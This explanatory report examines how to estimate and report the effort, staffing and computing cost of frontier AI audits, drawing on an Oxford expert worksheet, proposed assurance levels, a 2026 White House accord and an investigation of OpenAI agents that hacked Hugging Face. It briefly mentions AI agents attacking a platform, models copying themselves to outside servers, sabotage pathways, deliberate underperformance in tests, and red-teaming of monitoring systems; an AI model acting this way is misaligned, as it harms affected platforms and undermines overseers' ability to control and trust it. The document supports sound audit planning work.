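# Uncertainty in resource estimates for frontier AI audits, and how to report it

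## What a frontier AI audit is and how its effort is estimated

In a frontier AI audit, an outside body checks an advanced AI developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, using information that the developer does not publish. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. An audit takes specialist staff, time and computing power, and governments, AI companies and auditors need to know roughly how much of each before they can plan one. Few such audits have taken place, so past accounts give little guidance. Most estimates rely on expert judgement, and for some tasks the high figure is ten times the low one.

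An audit combines verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. However, they counted a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR had examined a risk report by the AI company Anthropic.

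### The parts of an audit

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks of an audit into four groups, which are governance, data, model evaluation and cybersecurity. Governance auditors look at how the company assigns responsibility, records risks and prepares for emergencies. Data auditors ask where the training data came from and check it for copyright, privacy and bias problems. Model evaluation is the broadest group and includes standard tests, studies of how people use the model, and red-teaming, in which specialists spend long sessions trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. Cybersecurity auditors try to break into the company's systems, and they test how it responds to an attack. For each group, an estimate must count the work of collecting the evidence, judging it and managing the project.

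Brundage and colleagues would also include the company's computing hardware in the audit. A developer can train or run a powerful model without announcing it, and records of chip use are one way for an auditor to find out.

A single benchmark run covers much less than an audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the score describes one version of one model under the test conditions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one component as a finding about the whole company. The company may use riskier models internally, or may change the tested model's settings a week later. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. For its first Frontier Risk Report, by contrast,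 METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the four companies use them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Developers also test their own models, often at length. Outside evaluators bring a different perspective and specialised knowledge, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and they have no product to launch. Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure on a company's safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. What a company spends on internal testing is a poor guide to the cost of an audit, because outside auditors have to learn systems that the staff already know, and in a more thorough audit they also repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check the results.

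### Threat models and access

The amount of model evaluation depends heavily on how many threat models the audit has to cover. A threat model describes who or what could cause which harm with an AI system, and how. It has to be specific enough to test. For example, "Criminals use the model to attack a hospital" is too vague unless it also specifies the criminals' skills, the stage of the attack at which they start using the model, and what the model gives them that a search engine would not. Some threat models have no human attacker, such as one in which a model copies itself to an outside server against its developer's wishes.

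Each threat model can require its own tests and specialists. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. Brundage and colleagues found that companies and evaluators usually don't publish their threat models in any detail, so an outside estimator can't simply count the threats.

Effort also depends on how much access the auditor has to the model. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the score the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity as it runs. Stein and colleagues put evidence from outside the model, such as usage records and facilities, in a separate category.

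Audits with deeper access let auditors do more, and they cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with black-box access, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They suggest $1 million or more for an audit with grey-box access over several months, and several million dollars a year for continuous work with white-box access. They describe these as loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and give no task list to support them.

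### Building an estimate from tasks

A bottom-up estimate is a total reached by listing the tasks, estimating each one and adding them up. For each task the estimator multiplies the number of staff by the time they need:

effort per audit = (staff × duration) for task 1 + (staff × duration) for task 2 + … and so on to the last task

Estimators usually measure effort in person-months, where one person-month is one person working full time for a month. They multiply the effort per audit by the number of audits a year to get the yearly workload. Dividing that by twelve gives the number of full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person employed full time. Estimators then calculate a budget by pricing the labour and adding computing, travel, secure premises and other non-labour costs.

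Here is a small example with invented figures.

| Task | Staff | Months | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance review | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Data review | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model evaluation | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Security tests | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One audit | | | 16 |

Five such audits a year take 80 person-months, or about 6.7 FTE. If a person-month costs $20,000, labour costs $1.6 million. Computing and other expenses of $200,000 per audit add $1 million, for a yearly total of $2.6 million.

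Suppose the estimator is sure of every figure except the number of staff for model evaluation, which could be anywhere from 3 to 30. Model evaluation then takes between 4.5 and 45 person-months. The other three lines add only 7 person-months, so the whole audit takes between 11.5 and 52, and the yearly staffing ranges from about 5 to about 22 FTE.

Some real cases can be compared with the invented ones. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's premises over six days to understand what the agents had done. Three people for six days makes 18 person-days, a little under one person-month. The whole job took at least that much, because this figure leaves out any analysis and writing they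 did elsewhere, and the published report is 91 pages long.

Computing is also easy to undercount, because AI companies sometimes provide it for free. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use of free tokens from them. Tokens are the units in which companies meter and charge for the use of a model. An estimate of an evaluation's cost based on METR's spending would therefore miss most of the cost of computing.

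### Inferring an estimate from other fields

A top-down estimate is a total inferred from what comparable work has needed elsewhere, rather than from a list of tasks. Stein and colleagues made one from the staffing of regulators in other industries. For medical devices, they attributed about 1,207 staff at the US Food and Drug Administration to auditing work and divided that by industry revenue of about $185 billion, which gives 6.5 people per billion dollars. They estimated the advanced AI industry at $25 billion, so the same ratio gives about 160 people, which they published as a range of 100 to 200.

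This method is attractive because a real agency's headcount already includes the work that people forget to put on a task list. Its weakness is that AI may not resemble medical devices in the ways that matter, and Stein and colleagues concede that an industry's size does not necessarily track its need for audits. Scaling from a regulator gives the staff of a whole agency, while adding up tasks gives the effort for one audit, so comparing the two results requires assuming a number of audits a year. Stein and colleagues used both methods, checking their top-down figure against a bottom-up one drawn from eleven experts' answers to a worksheet.

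### What a range can mean

Suppose an evaluator reports that an audit takes 10 to 50 person-months. Readers cannot tell from the figures alone why the range is so wide. There are at least three possible reasons, and each calls for a different response.

One kind of uncertainty is variation between audits. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, to find weaknesses. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. The second job took twice the labour of the first. Both figures are known, so more research would not narrow the gap. A planner needs to know the average and the spread, and to keep some staff in reserve for larger jobs.

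Not knowing how much effort a single audit will take is a different kind of uncertainty. If nobody has yet tested a model for some new ability, the evaluator may not know whether the work will take two person-months or twenty. The audit will take one particular amount of effort, and a pilot can narrow the range beforehand.

An estimate's range can also be wide because nobody has yet made a choice that affects the work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators of the Hugging Face incident to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Including the preceding weeks would presumably have taken longer. Before OpenAI settled the dates, an estimate might have spanned both versions, and only that decision, not further study, could have narrowed it. While the scope is undecided, one figure for each option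 is more useful than a single range across all of them.

A regulator who mistakes an undecided scope for ignorance may commission a study when it needed to meet and decide the scope. An evaluator who mistakes ignorance for ordinary variation may expect overruns to average out over several contracts, when all its quotes are too low for the same reason.

### Who needs the figure

A regulator needs to estimate the yearly workload because it has to hire people well before the audits begin. It also has to plan for peaks, since several developers may release models in the same month. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for these peaks.

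An evaluator preparing a quote cares about one audit. If the price is fixed, the evaluator bears any overrun and may be tempted to stay on budget by testing less. A developer has to budget for the fee, the computing, and the hours its own engineers spend setting up access and answering questions. A count of auditors does not include those engineers' hours. The developer will also want to know the calendar time. Person-months do not show this, because twelve person-months could be twelve people for a month or one person for a year.

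Lawmakers and funders also need the estimate to avoid requiring more audits than the available auditors can do properly, which Brundage and colleagues warn would encourage corner-cutting. Demand is already rising. In a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six large US technology companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### A small and fast-growing supply

The organisations that might do this work are small. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In October 2026 CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and not all of them are technical. Stein and colleagues thought that auditing could take hundreds of staff at a public body overseeing the industry in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

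Funding has grown much faster than headcount. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The last two figures are not fully comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but the increase is still large.

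CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It builds benchmarks for particular industries, so only part of that growth adds to audit capacity. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

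## The 2024 Oxford estimate of staff needed per audit

In the first half of 2024, eleven experts estimated how many people each task in an AI audit would need, and for how long. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), first released as *Public vs Private Bodies*, gives the results in a worksheet in an appendix. Four of the paper's five authors were at the University of Oxford and the other was at the Hertie School in Berlin.

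The worksheet covers an audit of one foundation model (a general-purpose model that other products can run on) or of one significant update before its release. Its examples are Google's Gemini, OpenAI's update from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Anthropic's update from Claude 2 to Claude 3. Both updates were new generations of model. Developers also release many smaller updates, and the worksheet has no rule for deciding which of these would need their own audits.

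### How the worksheet is laid out

Each row describes one task and lists the type of audit it belongs to, its purpose (such as collecting evidence), the work involved and the access to the model that the auditor needs. Two more columns give estimates of staff and time, one for the "status quo" in 2024 and the other for "in 1-3 years" if criticality is high. Stein and colleagues describe every figure as an 80 per cent range, so the true value should fall inside the range four times in five.

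The authors define criticality as a combination of four things: how much harm the technology could do to outsiders, how poorly people understand the risks, how hard it is to verify a company's statements, and how sensitive the information is. They describe the criticality of advanced AI as unclear and do not claim to know whether it would meet the condition. They also rated the industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, including these four. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86.

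The 1–3-year column gives the staff needed if the risks turn out to be serious, and a note above the worksheet calls these resources "ideal", as opposed to current. The column is therefore not a simple forecast. An auditor could have far fewer staff than this in 2026 without proving the estimate wrong, because a government or company may have paid for less than the ideal.

Two governance tasks show how the columns differ. For a review of the developer's quality management system (its internal procedures, such as who signs off a release and who handles complaints), the estimate rises from one person under the status quo to one to three people in the 1–3-year column, for two to eight weeks in both cases. For a review of the risk management system (the company's list of risks, its safeguards and its emergency procedures), it rises from one person to one or two, for one to four weeks in both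 cases. In both tasks, high criticality raises the maximum number of staff but not the minimum or the duration.

### The figures in person-months

To compare the tasks, one can convert each row into a range of person-months. The low end is the lowest number of staff multiplied by the shortest duration, and the high end is the highest number multiplied by the longest. For example, the quality management review takes between 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 8 = 24 person-weeks, which is half a person-month to six person-months, counting four weeks as a month. The table shows these ranges for the 1–3-year column.

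| Task | Staff | Duration | Low, person-months | High, person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management review | 1–3 | 2–8 weeks | 0.5 | 6 |
| Risk management review | 1–2 | 1–4 weeks | 0.25 | 2 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10–100 | 1 month | 10 | 100 |
| Propensity elicitation | 10–100 | 1 month | 10 | 100 |
| Human-interaction tests | 10–100 | 1 month | 10 | 100 |
| Systemic-impact tests | 10–100 | 1 month | 10 | 100 |
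| All other tasks together | | | about 13 | about 49 |
| Total | | | about 54 | about 457 |

The total ranges from about 54 to 457 person-months, a factor of more than eight. These figures are the sums of the low estimates and of the high estimates for all tasks. The total is not itself an 80 per cent range, because a single audit is unlikely to match the low estimate on every task or the high estimate on every task.

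Four tasks account for 40 person-months of the low estimate and 400 of the high one, or nearly 90 per cent of the high total. The rest of the audit, from governance to cybersecurity, takes between 14 and 57 person-months.

All four belong to model evaluation. Expert red-teaming relies on specialists in subjects such as biology or cyberattacks. Propensity elicitation tests what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and may require tools built around the model or analysis of its internal workings. Human-interaction tests measure how the model affects its users. Systemic-impact tests cover effects on society, and some of their methods did not exist when the experts gave their estimates. Stein and colleagues include "yet-to-be-developed audits of specific societal areas" in this category.

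At the high end, these four tasks would occupy 400 people for a month. Even one task at its upper figure would need more than twice as many people as METR employs. At the low end, the four tasks would need 40 people, which is most of the staff of an organisation of METR's size.

A yearly staffing figure also requires the number of audits per year, which the worksheet does not give. Elsewhere in the paper, Stein and colleagues assume an industry of six firms to calculate market concentration. If each firm released one major model or update a year, the audits would take between 27 and about 229 full-time staff. With two releases each, the twelve audits would take between 54 and 457. Stein and colleagues call the future volume of audits highly uncertain.

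Only some of these people would work for the regulator. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model evaluations, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. They would leave most governance and security audits, and simpler black-box tests, to private auditors under public supervision. A government following this advice would have to divide the rows between public bodies and private auditors before using the total to plan its own hiring.

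### Why the experts were unsure

The experts gave several reasons for their wide ranges. One was that the technology keeps changing, so a test that worked on one model may need rebuilding for the next. Another was the complexity of the threat models. If a harm takes several steps, auditors may have to test the model's contribution to each step, and then to the whole sequence.

They also mentioned the novelty of the capability. An auditor can reuse an existing test for a familiar capability, but for a new one somebody has to invent a test and check whether it measures the right thing. The depth of the risk area matters too, since asking a set of screening questions about chemistry takes far less time than running a study in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help.

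The remaining reasons were practical. Effort depends on whether the software and computer systems for running the tests are ready, and on how long it takes to set up the tests and interpret the results. Even for a standard benchmark, the auditor has to choose or develop the questions, format the data and connect the testing software to the model, which Stein and colleagues note can take substantial engineering work. A computer can then run the tests unattended, but the auditor still has to judge the scores and decide whether more tests are needed.

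A developer can prepare its infrastructure before the auditors arrive. The worksheet has only one range for each task, so a planner cannot tell how much this preparation would narrow a range of 10 to 100 people.

### How the answers became one range

Eleven people contributed to the worksheet, but each cell contains a single answer. It is unclear how the authors merged the individual estimates, and the method can change the answer substantially.

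Suppose six experts expect a task to take 10 to 20 people and five expect it to take 80 to 100. Combining the lowest low and the highest high would give a range of 10 to 100, the same result as if all eleven experts had answered 10 to 100. Averaging the lows and averaging the highs would give about 42 to 56, a narrow range that doesn't overlap with any expert's answer.

A reader of the worksheet therefore cannot tell whether a wide range reflects disagreement among the experts or doubt that they share. If they disagree, the next step is to ask what each of them had in mind, because some may have pictured a quick check and others a full investigation. If they share the same doubt, talking to them again will not help much, and trying the task out makes more sense. The label "80 per cent" is also hard to interpret without the individual answers, because a range from the lowest answer to the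 highest has no particular confidence level, even if each expert was 80 per cent confident in their own answer.

The small number of experts matters more for some tasks than for others. Stein and colleagues expect audits to need compliance auditors, security professionals, machine-learning engineers, specialists in dangerous subjects and social scientists. If the eleven respondents were spread evenly over those five professions, there would be about two from each. Some rows may reflect the judgement of two or three people who had done similar work, and educated guesses from the rest.

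### Staff and time as separate ranges

Rows with separate ranges for staff and duration pose another difficulty. The conversion to person-months above assumes that a small team could also finish quickly and that a large team could also be slow. This would be reasonable if simple audits needed fewer people and less time than complicated ones.

The ranges may instead describe a trade-off, in which extra staff finish the same work sooner. The quality management review would then take one person eight weeks (eight person-weeks) or three people two weeks (six person-weeks). The effort would vary little, whereas the conversion in the table gives a range of 2 to 24 person-weeks. It is unclear from the worksheet which reading is right.

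If staff and duration vary independently, multiplying the two lows also gives too extreme a figure. If there is a 10% chance that the team is smaller than its low figure and a 10% chance that the work is shorter than its low figure, the chance of both is only 1%. The converted range would then contain the true effort more than 80% of the time. None of this affects the four largest tasks, because their duration is fixed at one month.

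### Four tasks with the same range

The four largest tasks have identical ranges, which is surprising because they need different people and different access. Stein and colleagues associate adversarial testing with subject specialists and machine-learning experts who may need to see inside the model, and systemic-impact work with social scientists who study how people use it. There is no obvious reason for both to take 10 to 100 people exactly one month.

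Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the experts were thinking in orders of magnitude, and that "10 to 100" meant "tens of people". That would be a sensible answer about work that hardly anyone had done. But it would be much less precise than an 80 per cent range, and adding four such answers would make the total look more precise than any of them were.

The tasks may also overlap. The body of the paper treats human-interaction tests as one kind of systemic-impact evaluation, but the worksheet lists the two in separate rows. If both rows covered the same studies, counting the work once would reduce the total to between 44 and 357 person-months. If a single team did all four tasks within the same month, the total would fall to between 24 and 157 person-months. These are only possibilities, but they show that the total depends heavily on how the tasks are divided.

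The upper figure is also hard to reconcile with Stein and colleagues' assumption of up to a dozen auditors per threat. At that staffing level, a hundred people could investigate about eight threats at once, so the range of 10 to 100 may reflect variation in the number of threats. If so, a regulator that has already chosen its threats could use a much narrower range. As far as users can tell from the ranges, none of the four rows includes the number of threats.

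### Work that the rows do not separate or count

The headings describe the staff needed "to run/judge" an audit, so one number covers two different jobs, running tests and deciding what the evidence shows. An auditor can do the second using tests that somebody else ran. A regulator that only reviews a developer's results would presumably need far fewer people than one that repeats the tests.

Some of the governance descriptions are ambiguous in a similar way. The quality management row includes documenting a user manual, which is normally the developer's job. An auditor would check that the manual exists and is accurate. If some experts estimated the time to write the documents and others the time to read them, their estimates were for different tasks.

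The worksheet estimates capacity only in staff and has no row for computing, although Stein and colleagues count computing among an auditor's resources in their general framework. Red-teaming and propensity elicitation can involve running a model many thousands of times, so a budget based on the worksheet would need a separate estimate for computing. Counting only staff also affects comparisons over time. If auditors automate part of their testing, person-months will fall while computing costs rise, and the audit will look cheaper than it is.

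By design, the estimate also excludes audits of the products that companies build on top of a model, and work that follows an audit, such as publishing the results and enforcing any changes. The authors mention inspections of code and computing facilities as emerging types of audit, in addition to the main types they analyse.

### The authors' caveats and later versions

Stein and colleagues call their capacity estimates "initial, rough approximations" and say that the subject needs more dedicated research. They limit the estimates to a public body in an advanced economy, responsible for an industry the size of the American one in 2024.

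These warnings are easy to miss because the worksheet and the headline finding have appeared separately. The version in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on AI, ethics and society contains the caveats but refers readers to online appendices. The summary that Stein and colleagues published through the Oxford Martin School in October 2024 gives the headline figure of hundreds of employees but omits the ranges for individual tasks and the caveats.

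The authors revised the online paper in September 2024 and again in August 2025. The 2025 revision changed the title and reworded the abstract, often replacing "auditing" with "evaluation" and referring to the public bodies as AI safety institutes, the government organisations that test advanced models. The worksheet still has its original date of the first half of 2024, so its 1–3-year column covers early 2025 to mid-2027. The authors have not updated the ranges to reflect audits and evaluations done since then.

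## Uncertainty about what the audit must cover

The Oxford worksheet has no column for how thorough the auditors should be. An audit by an outside body can mean three weeks examining one model or several years examining the whole company. Much of the spread in estimates comes from this choice of scope. Even after the client sets the scope, the auditors may not know how many threats they will have to test.

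### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. An audit's level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusions. More confidence requires more time, more access to the company and usually more organisations. The last column of the table gives their January 2026 view of when each level would become feasible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Who does the work | What auditors can still miss | Feasible |
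|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Accredited organisations, possibly with subcontractors | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
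| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors and many subcontractors | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Lead auditors, subcontractors and probably governments | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

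At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure. At AAL-3, all the company's activities are in scope from the start, and auditors follow major decisions as they happen. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be trying hard to deceive its auditors, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

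Two years is about 35 times as long as three weeks, and an AAL-3 audit would also occupy more people at once. If one evaluator estimates 5 person-months for an audit and another estimates 150, they may agree about how long each task takes but have different levels in mind. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the level.

An audit's level leaves much of its scope undecided. An AAL-2 audit can cover one system or several. Brundage and colleagues list four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They accept that a single audit may focus on only part of the full scope. An AAL-2 audit of one system for misuse would be a much smaller job than one of five systems for all four categories.

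The amount of repeat work is also unclear. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to stop being valid when the company makes a material change, but they note that nobody has agreed on what counts as material. Auditors would have to return twelve times a year if every monthly update counted, but perhaps once or twice if only new generations of model did.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but otherwise leave open which companies need which level. They did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible when they wrote, and their dates for both assume large investments. There were no completed audits at those two levels on which to base estimates of the effort.

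### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the president had told federal officials to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

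According to the National Law Review, the companies promised to put internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. No law requires them to do any of this, and no agency supervises it.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for putting minimum standards for their internal controls in place, Reuters reported. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

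The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders sets no technical standard for what an auditor must examine, no testing methods and no qualifications for auditors. The text, which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for measures to stop models hacking into systems and for controls in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which are examples of the risks and not a complete list.

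Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so the workload depends on what controls the company has put in place. An auditor has far more to check at a company with thirty detailed controls than at one with five vague ones, so the company with weaker controls may well get the cheaper audit.

The order of the deadlines makes the work even harder to price, because an auditor who signs a contract in December may have to quote for testing controls whose minimum standards are not due until the end of January. The December announcement also refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous, whereas an auditor could assess a set of controls once a year.

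Audits at AAL-1, AAL-2 or AAL-3 would all meet the commitment as the accord words it, but Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates put their costs far apart. Six AAL-1 audits would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million in total, and six AAL-2 audits would cost $6 million or more. At AAL-3, assuming $3 million a year for each company, six audits would cost $18 million a year, ten times the lowest AAL-1 total.

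Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but the warning follows from what the signatories left out of the commitment.

Some companies are considering much wider access than the accord asks for. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, observing training and talking to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for their access, reporting and funding. Such work has no list of tasks whose effort can be added up, so the contract determines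 the amount of effort.

### How many threats, and how deep

Suppose the client and the auditor have agreed on a level, a set of systems and the categories of risk. The effort of testing then depends on the threat models:

effort on threats = number of threat models × average effort for each

The number of auditors needed depends partly on how people divide up the risks. For example, Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, split this one risk into eight pathways. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. At Stein and colleagues' upper figure of a dozen auditors per threat, auditing this risk would take 12 people if it counts as one threat and 96 if each pathway counts separately. Neither way of counting is wrong, so anyone who asks experts for "staff per threat" has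 to define a threat first.

The resources an audit needs depend on how deeply it tests claims as well as how many it covers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's sabotage was very low but not negligible, but judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. A client satisfied with the overall verdict could stop there, while one who wanted every supporting claim tested would have to pay for the extra work. The assurance levels also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues expect limited red-teaming at AAL-1, and extensive red-teaming at AAL-2 along with checks on whether the model deliberately performs badly in tests.

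New threats can also appear during the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge, which is sensible but makes the final workload harder to predict. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an audit starts with 10 threat models, and that examining each one reveals r further threats on average, which the auditors then have to examine in the same way. The expected total is

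10 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 10 ÷ (1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

If every second threat reveals a new one (r = 0.5), the auditors should expect to examine 20 threats. They should expect 50 at r = 0.8 and 100 at r = 0.9. So a planner who knows the starting list exactly could still be wrong about the total by a factor of ten. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. There don't seem to be any measurements of r for AI audits.

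### Whether open-ended threats make effort impossible to bound

This suggests an argument that nobody can put an upper limit on the effort an audit will take:

1. An audit has to examine every way in which the company's AI could cause serious harm.
2. Nobody can list all of these in advance, because general-purpose models turn out to have abilities and uses that their developers did not foresee.
3. Each new threat takes at least some minimum amount of work to examine.
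4. Therefore, whatever limit the estimator sets, enough new threats could turn up to exceed it.

Premise 1 is true of only some audits. It is close to what Brundage and colleagues have in mind for AAL-3, where everything is in scope, but it is false for AAL-1, where the auditor examines a particular system for a few weeks and reports the findings.

Premise 2 seems right, but it is too weak to support the conclusion. A hospital cannot list next year's emergency patients, but it can plan its staffing because it knows roughly how many usually come. Similarly, estimators who can't name future threats may still have some idea how many there will be. In the formula above, the argument works only if r is at least 1 or estimators have no good reason to think r is lower.

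Premise 3 is weaker than it looks because threats often share tests. For instance, measuring how well a model can hack helps an auditor judge both the danger from criminals who use it and the danger that it copies itself to an outside server. If each new threat took half as much work as the one before, even an endless series of them would take only twice the work of the first. Some threats will need entirely new tests, but on average, each extra threat may take less work as the audit goes on.

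The argument supports the conclusion that estimators have little basis for any particular limit on effort, but it doesn't show that effort is unlimited. AI auditors have only a handful of past cases to draw on, while the hospital has years of admissions records.

A client can set an end point for the audit by fixing the budget or giving the auditor a fixed list of questions. A fixed budget caps the effort, but it leaves the client uncertain how much assurance the money will buy. Desai warns that outsiders may take a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system.

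A list of questions limits an audit's work less tightly than a budget does. An auditor can answer "Did the model try to conceal its actions?" after reading ten records or ten thousand, and the wording of the question doesn't determine how many to read.

### The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for their investigation of the Hugging Face hack and a planned two days at OpenAI's premises. Because both were set in advance, they can be compared with what the investigation went on to cover and how long it took.

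OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the reviewers examined dated from 7 July or later. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics on METR's list, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing the problem.

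The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six because of the amount of evidence, although the questions they were investigating stayed the same. This raised the total from 6 person-days to 18, an overrun of 200 per cent. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one AI agent, and then asked for more. OpenAI invited them back twice as it supplied more data and answered their questions about it.

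| End of visit | Person-days on site so far | Transcripts so far | Share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 6 | about 285 | about 30% |
| 6 August | 12 | about 285 | about 30% |
| 16 August | 18 | about 1,300 | just over 90% |

The two percentages are not exactly comparable, because the lower one comes from a sample of the agents' messages about the attack and the higher one from a sample of all their messages on the same channel. Still, the difference is large enough to show that with a strict two-day budget, the investigators would have answered the questions from less than a third of the activity. They would not have known that fraction, because OpenAI calculated it only in August. In their draft after the first visit, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

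At that point they offered OpenAI a choice between finishing quickly, with a description of the gaps in the data, and waiting for a broader set. OpenAI at first chose to finish quickly, but later collected most of the missing transcripts. It was therefore still deciding how much assurance it wanted after the work had begun.

After six days, the investigators still had not examined everything. They had used AI to search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. They added four of these searches during the last visit, one of them after follow-up work had uncovered behaviour that an earlier search had missed. For three of the twelve behaviours, they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the full set of transcripts.

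The case therefore only partly supports the client's reply. A strict budget would have limited the effort, but the audit would have provided much less assurance. The fixed list of questions did not limit the effort at all.

The days on site were also a small part of the cost. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. Most transcripts were too long to read in full, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. Between the first visit and the last, OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, so a day on site in August could yield much more analysis than a day in July.

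METR took no payment from OpenAI, but if each investigator's time is valued at $2,000 a day, the 18 person-days on site come to $36,000. The computing cost about 11 times as much, and the two would be equal only at a rate of about $22,000 a day. A budget based on the planned labour alone would have been $12,000, compared with about $436,000 for the on-site labour and computing together. These comparisons would change if computing were priced differently.

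The labour figure is too low, however, because the investigators also wrote several drafts off site, responded to feedback and negotiated over redactions until late August. If all three investigators had worked on the case every weekday from 29 July to publication on 26 August, they would have spent 63 person-days on it, or $126,000 at the same rate. The true figure is probably between 18 and 63 person-days, and computing would cost more than labour in either case. These figures exclude the time of OpenAI's staff, who collected the data and reviewed the drafts. Nine of its researchers also spoke with the investigators in some depth.

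This investigation covered one incident and was not a full audit. The investigators did not review how the company is run, test its security or look for dangers unrelated to the attack. Multiplying their 18 person-days by some number of threats would not give a sensible estimate for an audit, and a single overrun is weak evidence of how often such plans fail.

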